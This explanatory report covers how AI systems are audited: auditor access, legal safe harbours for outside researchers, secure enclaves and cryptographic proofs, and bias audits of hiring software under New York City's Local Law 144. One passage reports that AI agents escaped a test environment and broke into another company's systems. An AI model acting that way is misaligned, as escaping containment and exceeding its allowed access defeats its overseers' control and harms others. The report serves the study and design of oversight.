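When lies are rare, even a good lie detector can give an auditor mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, it will flag 900 lies and 49,950 honest replies in every million. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged replies would be lies, so someone would have to check them by other means.

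The experiments do not settle the argument that Casper and colleagues began, because they did not test access to weights, training data or documents. But they do give regulators good reason to start with the question an audit has to answer. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. A fairness audit might require thousands of decisions but no access to the model's internals, while an audit for deception might require access to at least one hidden layer and several kinds of lie to test on.

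An auditor also needs time and the freedom to ask questions. In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

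### Legal risks for uninvited auditors

Those investigators had OpenAI's consent. Researchers who test a product without an invitation can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the major AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find flaws, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to deter abuse, but the terms also apply to people who want to report a problem.

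OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney reportedly all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its software reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Midjourney's terms also threatened legal action against users who cost it money by infringing intellectual property.

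Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose less sensitive topics as a result, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research. The sample left out anyone who had given up, so it may understate how many people the rules deter.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. How the first law applies to someone who only types a clever question into a chatbot is legally complicated, and a researcher may not want to pay for a lawsuit to find out. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked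 the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over "good-faith security research". This offers some protection from criminal charges, but a company can still sue. The policy also defines such research as work on security flaws, which does not obviously include a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women.

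### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under both laws and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. In return, researchers would leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

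The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Under their existing policies, Meta and Anthropic made that decision themselves, so researchers who had annoyed them most could rely on the protection least.

Under a technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance. The University of Michigan has already done something similar for access to data about Meta's users.

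One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that abuse would remain illegal. This reply is weaker when applied to blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before any court has seen the evidence. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from abusers is the hard part. Approval in advance seems safer for tests of dangerous abilities, while a quick appeal would probably be enough for tests of bias.

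OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope was unclear. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, none of the seven developers examined gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for a safe harbour to American policymakers, arguing that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

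In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing, which gives researchers authorisation and legal protection. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the aim was to give AI testers the freedom that the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier framework had given security researchers. Researchers still have to check whether a company has adopted it.

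Companies have given evaluators they invite more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had received before. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

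Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Six people with deep access also cannot replace a large number of outsiders. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that external researchers and ordinary users often see behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test. These outsiders would gain more from a dependable safe harbour than from Anthropic hosting another evaluator.

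## Auditing a system without revealing proprietary information

A company that opens its system to an auditor may worry that its secrets will reach a competitor. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. Contracts, special hardware and cryptography can all reduce these risks, but each still requires some trust in another party.

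### What each side wants to keep secret

An audit may put five things at risk:

- Model weights: anyone who copies them can run the product. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and there is growing concern that stolen weights could endanger national security.
- Training data: these may include personal records, material that competitors would like to have, or copyrighted works whose owners might sue.
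- Users' data: the people who wrote the chat logs or loan applications did not agree to an audit.
- Test questions: Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study of 31 language models which found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of them.
- Findings: a description of how to get around a safeguard is useful to criminals until the company fixes the fault.

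The auditor usually writes the test questions and the company holds the weights and data, so a method that keeps one party's information secret can still reveal the other's.

### Confidentiality agreements and reading rooms

The simplest method is for the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and read documents in a room, or on a computer, that the company controls. The company may ban phones and copying, and check the auditor's notes for secrets before the notes leave the building. The auditor then writes a report based on what they read.

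The auditor sees all the material in the room, and the company learns what the auditor asked to see. The company has to trust the auditor to keep the material confidential, because it can sue over a leak but cannot undo one. The auditor also relies on the company to provide the right documents. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations. The study's author partly blamed managers for screening the information and interviews beforehand. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking for a list of all the relevant documents and choosing some at random.

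Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to protect the most sensitive material. The company could show it only to some of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement. If the material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditor. The auditor would then depend on its output, so they would want a say in choosing the model and its instructions.

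A non-disclosure agreement is easier to justify when it covers an audit's evidence than when it covers the results. HireVue's agreement, for example, covered the results, which made it hard for readers to discuss them in public.

Cryptography does not help much with interviews or board minutes, so auditors of whole companies will probably still need agreements like these.

### Testing through a fixed interface

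The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software without reading its source code. NIST specifies how the software must accept photographs and return results. Developers submit a compiled version, which is hard for a person to read. NIST runs it on its own machines, using photographs that the developers have not seen, and publishes the error rates.

NIST learns how well the software performs but little about how it works, and the developers do not see the test photographs. The developers have to trust NIST not to leak or reverse-engineer their software. The public also has to trust NIST to test for the right things, and for years it did not test for differences between demographic groups.

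A standard interface suits face recognition because all the programs do much the same job. Developers of frontier models would be harder to persuade to send their weights to an outside laboratory, so auditors usually send their questions to the developer's own servers. This keeps the weights safe but lets the developer see the questions. The developer can promise not to store them, but the auditor cannot easily check.

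### Remote queries

An auditor who needs a company's data can send a program to the data instead of taking a copy. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software for this called PySyft. The company keeps the real data on its server and gives the auditor made-up data in the same format. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the made-up data. The company checks what the program would reveal and, if it approves, runs the program on the real data and sends back only the result.

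Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform recommends violent videos more often to teenagers than to adults. The program could return two percentages, with no names or viewing histories. The company would still need to refuse requests about very small groups, because a percentage for a group of one would reveal information about that person.

The French video platform Dailymotion tried this with OpenMined in 2023, as part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the trial as the first use of such a tool for outside research on social media, and mentions similar work with Twitter and LinkedIn. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outsiders used PySyft to examine a private training dataset held by EleutherAI, a research group. This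 was mainly a demonstration of the method, and the choice of test was secondary.

The company learns what the researcher wants to know, and can refuse. The researcher has to trust the company to run the program on genuine and complete data.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave reduces the need for this trust. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also uses a secret key it holds to sign a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check which software will handle their data.

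Trask and colleagues describe how a company and an auditor can use an enclave to test a model without showing each other their secrets:

1. They agree on a test, and one of them rents a computer with an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special powers.
2. Each checks that the signed fingerprint matches software that they trust.
3. The company sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test questions.
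4. Each reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either can hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever they agreed on.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an early version of secure-enclave evaluation in 2024. They used harmless stand-ins, GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

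In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides, using its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit where Brundage works, tested the model with questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

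Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in the protection. Some of Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected or restricted to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

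An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so AVERI had to trust Google more than one might expect from the word "cryptographic". The arrangement was still better than sending the questions to Google's ordinary servers, where Google could have obtained them just by keeping a log.

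Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, report no test scores. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but the public cannot learn from it whether Gemini is safe.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed to run an enclave on a modern graphics processor (GPU) at less than 5 per cent. Older designs are much more expensive to run. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave about doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and nobody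 has yet reported a double-blind test on that scale.

Enclaves can also have security flaws. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the one WhatsApp uses to run AI features on private messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protections. An auditor could repeat a test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so a false result would require a flaw in all of them. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, this makes a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions.

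### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, and it needs no special hardware. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers, so no single computer has enough to work out the original numbers.

Suppose the company's secret number is 7 and the auditor's is 5, and they want to learn only the sum. The company splits 7 into 19 and −12, and the auditor splits 5 into −3 and 8. Computer A receives 19 and −3 and adds them to get 16. Computer B receives −12 and 8 and gets −4. The computers publish these totals, which add up to 12. Each side could subtract its own number from this sum to find the other's, but a score that summarises thousands of test answers reveals far less.

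Each computer can add secret numbers on its own, but to multiply them the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word. The parties also have to trust the people who run the computers not to combine their pieces. Versions that need less computation rely on everyone following the instructions, which an auditor cannot take for granted. Even a secure version does not prove that the company entered the same model that its customers use.

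*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training a small image classifier with a version that resists cheating might require the computers to exchange 5 petabytes of data, for which a cloud provider would charge about $450,000. An audit that only ran a finished model would require them to exchange much less data.

### A worked example of a zero-knowledge proof

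A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In an audit, the statement might be that a company's secret model achieved a certain score on the auditor's test.

Suppose a company sells a model that approves or rejects loan applications. It claims that the approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. The audit could follow the order that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *zkLLMPoT*:

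1. The auditor and the company agree on how to calculate the score and what counts as a pass.
2. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test cases and send them to the company. In this example, there are 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women.
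4. The company runs the model, which approves 620 of the men and 540 of the women.
5. The company sends the auditor the score and a proof that the committed model produced it.
6. The auditor's computer checks the proof.

The score is the demographic parity gap:

620 ÷ 1,000 − 540 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08, or eight percentage points

The company has therefore missed its target. If it claimed a gap of three points instead, it would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed the check.

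The auditor learns the score and the general design of the model, but not the weights. Whether the auditor also sees the 2,000 individual decisions depends on the type of proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, note that releasing every decision is simpler, but that others could use the decisions to train a copy of the model. The company can instead prove only the final score, which takes more computing.

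The proof is mathematical, so neither side has to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider. However, the company sees the test cases, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. An enclave protects the test cases better.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof establishes the exact gap for these 2,000 applications, but not for any others. Even if the auditor drew them at random from real applicants, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be from about four to 12 points, so the company could argue it had kept its promise. If the applications came from only one city, or the auditor made them up, the result might be a poor guide to how the model treats the company's customers.

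The order of the steps also matters, because a company that knows the test cases before it commits to a model can prepare one that does well on them and badly elsewhere. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, produced a model with a valid proof of over 99 per cent accuracy on known test data. Its accuracy on new data of the same kind was under 30 per cent. The remedy is to use test data that are independent of both the model and its training data.

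The company might also commit to a fair model and give its customers another one. South and colleagues suggest that customers or auditors could challenge individual decisions. If an applicant has a rejection letter, the company would have to prove that the committed model rejects that application. It would not need to do this for every customer. If a share s of decisions differ from those of the committed model, and the auditor challenges k decisions at random, the probability of catching at least one is:

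1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of decisions differ, 59 challenges give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The auditor has to get these decisions from customers, because the company could otherwise hand over only the ones that match.

The company also has to publish a new commitment and undergo a new test whenever it updates the model. A chatbot is harder to check than a loan model because it may answer the same question differently each time. A proof about the weights alone also does not cover the filters and standing instructions that affect what customers see.

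Enclaves offer another way to check which model customers are using. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model. Anthropic is researching servers whose trustworthiness can be proven, to protect its users' data and its model weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

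### How long proofs take and what they cost

The general-purpose tool that South and colleagues described in 2024 was practical only for small models. It proved the output of a simple image classifier in about three seconds. Proving a single token from a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file.

Systems designed for language models can handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time of 388 seconds for one such system, zkLLM, also from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added them up, without running a complete proof on a real model of that size.

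| Source | Model size (parameters) | What is proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One token of output | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | 3.5 million | One training step on one image | Up to 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, testing zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
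| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds (estimated) | Under 0.5 seconds |

The researchers used different hardware and proved different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. If each of the 2,000 loan applications needed its own proof, zkLLM would take about nine days on one machine. The 13-billion-parameter model would take about three days if each application were 512 tokens long. More machines would shorten these times. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work on one proof at once.

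Frontier models are far larger. Liang and colleagues found that calculating the commitment takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters. If that rate held, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half on the same GPU. The company would need to do this only once per model version, but generating the proofs would take additional time.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculated the cost of several kinds of audit with their own system, ZKAudit, which can also prove that a model came from a particular set of training data:

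- Checking whether a film recommendation system was suppressing a particular item cost $0.42 for an estimate of its rank to within 5 per cent, and $10.59 for one to within 1 per cent.
- Checking an image classifier's 1,020 training images for copyrighted work, or for the balance of demographic groups, cost $108.
- Finding out how the recommendations would change if the training data were different cost $8,456, because the researchers had to prove the training twice.

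They compare the last figure with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison makes ZKAudit look cheaper than it would be in practice, since the recommendation system was small and the price includes only computing. People would still have to choose the test, collect the data and interpret the result.

A company can also prove that it followed a fairness rule when it trained a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called Confidential-PROFITT that does this for decision trees, which are much simpler than language models.

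Faster methods offer less protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that a company commit to all the intermediate numbers from one run of a model and then reveal a few for checking. The commitment takes about six milliseconds. But the company has to reveal some of its weights with each check, and the method relies on assumptions about how the calculations of different models differ. The method might be good enough for routine checks of which model is running, with full proofs reserved for disputes.

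### Are trade secrets a good reason to refuse an audit?

AI companies have serious reasons for secrecy. A thief can copy a model's weights in full, and nobody can take them back after a leak. A rival could use them at once, and criminals could remove the model's safeguards. Companies also have a duty to protect the privacy of their users, who may have told a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

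Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they surveyed has some way to give auditors access to confidential information. Inspectors enter private premises and read internal records, and accountants examine a company's finances before outsiders may see them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely share secrets with potential buyers, testing laboratories and security experts hired to break into their systems.

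Other industries also have trade secrets and private records, and they have found ways to let auditors in. That is a good reply to a company that refuses all access, but a weaker argument for giving auditors a copy of the weights. Weights can be stolen, unlike a nursing home, and a current model keeps its value better than last year's accounts. The survey also records what auditors may see, but not how often they leak it. Many of those auditors need accreditation and could lose it for misconduct, whereas few AI auditors are licensed.

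Few audits require the auditor to take away a copy of the model's weights. An auditor can test loan decisions using only the decisions themselves, and can read safety records in a reading room. When a test requires access to the model's internals, the auditor can run it on the company's premises or, if the model is small enough, in a secure enclave.

Companies have also cited privacy and intellectual property to stop scrutiny they did not want. Raji and colleagues give the example of New York University researchers who received a letter ordering them to stop studying how Facebook delivers advertisements. A regulator could therefore require a company that refuses access to say exactly what it is protecting, from whom, and why none of the available methods would protect it.

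## Measuring bias, and New York City's audits of hiring software

An auditor who has obtained a company's hiring decisions still has to choose how to measure bias in them. The common measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions, and all of them are unreliable for small groups.

### Four measures of the same decisions

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software picks 40 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The simplest measure is the selection rate:

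selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

This is 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. An auditor can subtract one rate from the other to get the demographic parity gap, as in the earlier loan example, or divide them:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, and the gap is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

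An error-rate gap compares the software's mistakes. One version looks only at applicants who would have done the job well:

error-rate gap = share of suitable women rejected − share of suitable men rejected

The ratio and the gap are calculated from the same two selection rates but can give different impressions. If an employer selects 4 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women, the gap is only two percentage points, but women are half as likely as men to be selected. If it selects 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women, the ratio is fairly high, at 0.83, but the gap is 15 percentage points and women are two and a half times as likely as men to be rejected.

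Software can also select men and women at the same rate but make more mistakes about women. Suppose 40 of the men and 60 of the women are suitable, and the software picks 40 suitable people from each group. The impact ratio is 1 and the demographic parity gap is zero, but the software has rejected a third of the suitable women and none of the suitable men. If only 30 of the women had been suitable, software that made no errors would have had an impact ratio of 0.75.

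Error rates seem closer to what most people mean by fairness, but they are hard to calculate because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It could use managers' ratings of past employees to estimate who is suitable, but any bias in the ratings would carry over into the audit. Selection rates require only a record of who applied, who was selected and which group each person belongs to.

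### The four-fifths guideline

American regulators have long used a guideline based on the impact ratio. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" (federal guideline, quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Adverse impact means that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.8.

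The guideline does not determine whether an employer has broken the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to defend its test by showing that it is relevant to the job, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose a discrimination case. Critics also say that no good evidence supports four-fifths over any other fraction.

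### How many people an audit needs

The guideline also takes no account of chance. The auditor wants to know how the software would treat men and women like these in the long run, and 200 applicants are only a sample. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the margin is about 0.13, so the long-run gap could plausibly range from 23 percentage points in men's favour to three in women's favour. The software fails the four-fifths guideline, but the auditor cannot rule out that it selects men and women at the same rate in the long run.

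With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the margin falls to about 0.04, and chance becomes a poor explanation for the gap. The same reasoning gives a plausible range for the impact ratio:

| Applicants in each group | Plausible gap (men minus women) | Plausible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 to 23 points | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6 to 14 points | 0.66 to 0.85 |

If the observed ratio is 0.75, even 1,000 people in each group are too few to show that the long-run ratio is below 0.8. The auditor would need about 3,600 in each group. Large samples can also reveal differences too small to breach the guideline. If software selected 40 per cent of 10,000 men and 38 per cent of 10,000 women, the gap would almost certainly be real, but the ratio would be 0.95.

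An auditor should therefore decide in advance the smallest difference that matters, then ask for enough decisions to detect it. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which more queries improved fairness audits more than deeper access did.

### Small groups

Audits become much less reliable when they divide applicants by both race and sex. The rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which requires bias audits of hiring software, contain a sample audit in which the software selects seven of 17 Native American women. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. If the software had selected one more woman from this group, the ratio would have been 0.90.

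A second sample audit, of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", divides 168 people into 14 groups, some with only four members. The lowest ratio is 0.33. Fair software could produce a ratio about that low by chance, even though it looks like severe discrimination. If everyone in 14 groups of 12 had an even chance of a high score, then on average about 74 per cent of the highest-scoring group and about 26 per cent of the lowest-scoring group would get one, a ratio of roughly 0.35.

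Part of the problem is that the auditor compares every group with whichever one did best, and a small group can come first by luck. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed an auditor who objected to this. The auditor said that analysts traditionally chose the groups to protect before they looked at the data.

New York's rules allow auditors to leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. This prevents some misleading ratios, but it also hides the ratios of the groups that employers see least often. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that employers had omitted 20 per cent of the ratios in an early set of published audits for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Auditors could instead publish every ratio with its margin of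 error and combine several years of data for the smallest groups.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year.

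The duty to get an audit falls on employers, although most rent the software from a vendor. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, if the other says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Software that searches a database for people to invite to apply is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

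Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For software that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can miss bias among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, of whom 15 are men. The official impact ratio is 1, even though women are interviewed at a third of the rate for men.

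The law does not require error-rate gaps, margins of error, or results by age or disability.

The data should come from real use of the software. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. But *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from.

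An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit they work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since employers and vendors hire the auditors. The department does not approve auditors, and the rules do not stop them from selling other services to the same client. Before the rules were final, Raji and colleagues cited the city's mandate as an example of a policy based on the assumption that audits will be internal. The final rules excluded employees, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as in the HireVue and Pymetrics audits.

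Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Candidates can ask for an alternative selection process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one.

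Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the "bias audit" it requires is closer to an evaluation. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Employers can be fined for failing to get the audit, publish the summary or give the notice. The fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

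### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law by asking 155 students at Cornell University to act as job-seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and online profiles of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and then wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

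The sample was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers drew it at random from a list of leading internship providers, firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. It therefore leaned towards professional jobs, and including employers from the pilot probably made published audits look more common than they were. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

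The students found no audit report for about 95 per cent of these employers, but the study cannot show how many of them broke the law. Some may not use such software, may have correctly decided that the law does not cover the way they use it, or may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look. Others may have broken the law because they had never heard of it, were using the software while they looked for an auditor, or had commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for these cases, which an outsider cannot tell apart.

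Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Those claims may all be true, but nobody outside the companies could check them. Two employers sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a future law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Such a law would cover some software that has little influence on hiring, but an outsider could tell much more easily whether an employer needed an audit.

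### What the published audits leave out

In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the search began, though it may simply have stopped using the software.

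Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio on a public website could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Such a case could cost an employer much more than the city's fines, which could reach $547,500 a year for a violation that continued every day. The city would also have to discover that the audit existed before it could fine the employer. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

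Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found that 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier result, which counted ratios rather than audits. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of all audits with 30 ratios each would contain at least one low ratio. Some of those low ratios would also be due to chance, especially in small groups.

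Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing people belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + missing people)

highest possible rate = (known selected + missing people) ÷ (known applicants + missing people)

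In the example of 100 women, of whom the software selected 30, suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20 to 53 per cent, depending on how many of the 50 the software selected. With the men's rate still at 40 per cent, the impact ratio could be between 0.5 and 1.33.

By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

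Some audits revealed almost nothing about hiring. One used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. Pooling data across employers made it hard to tell how a particular employer used the software, and several companies posted results for HireVue's tools that seemed to come from the same analysis. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

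Companies nevertheless made broad claims about these results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

### What the auditors said

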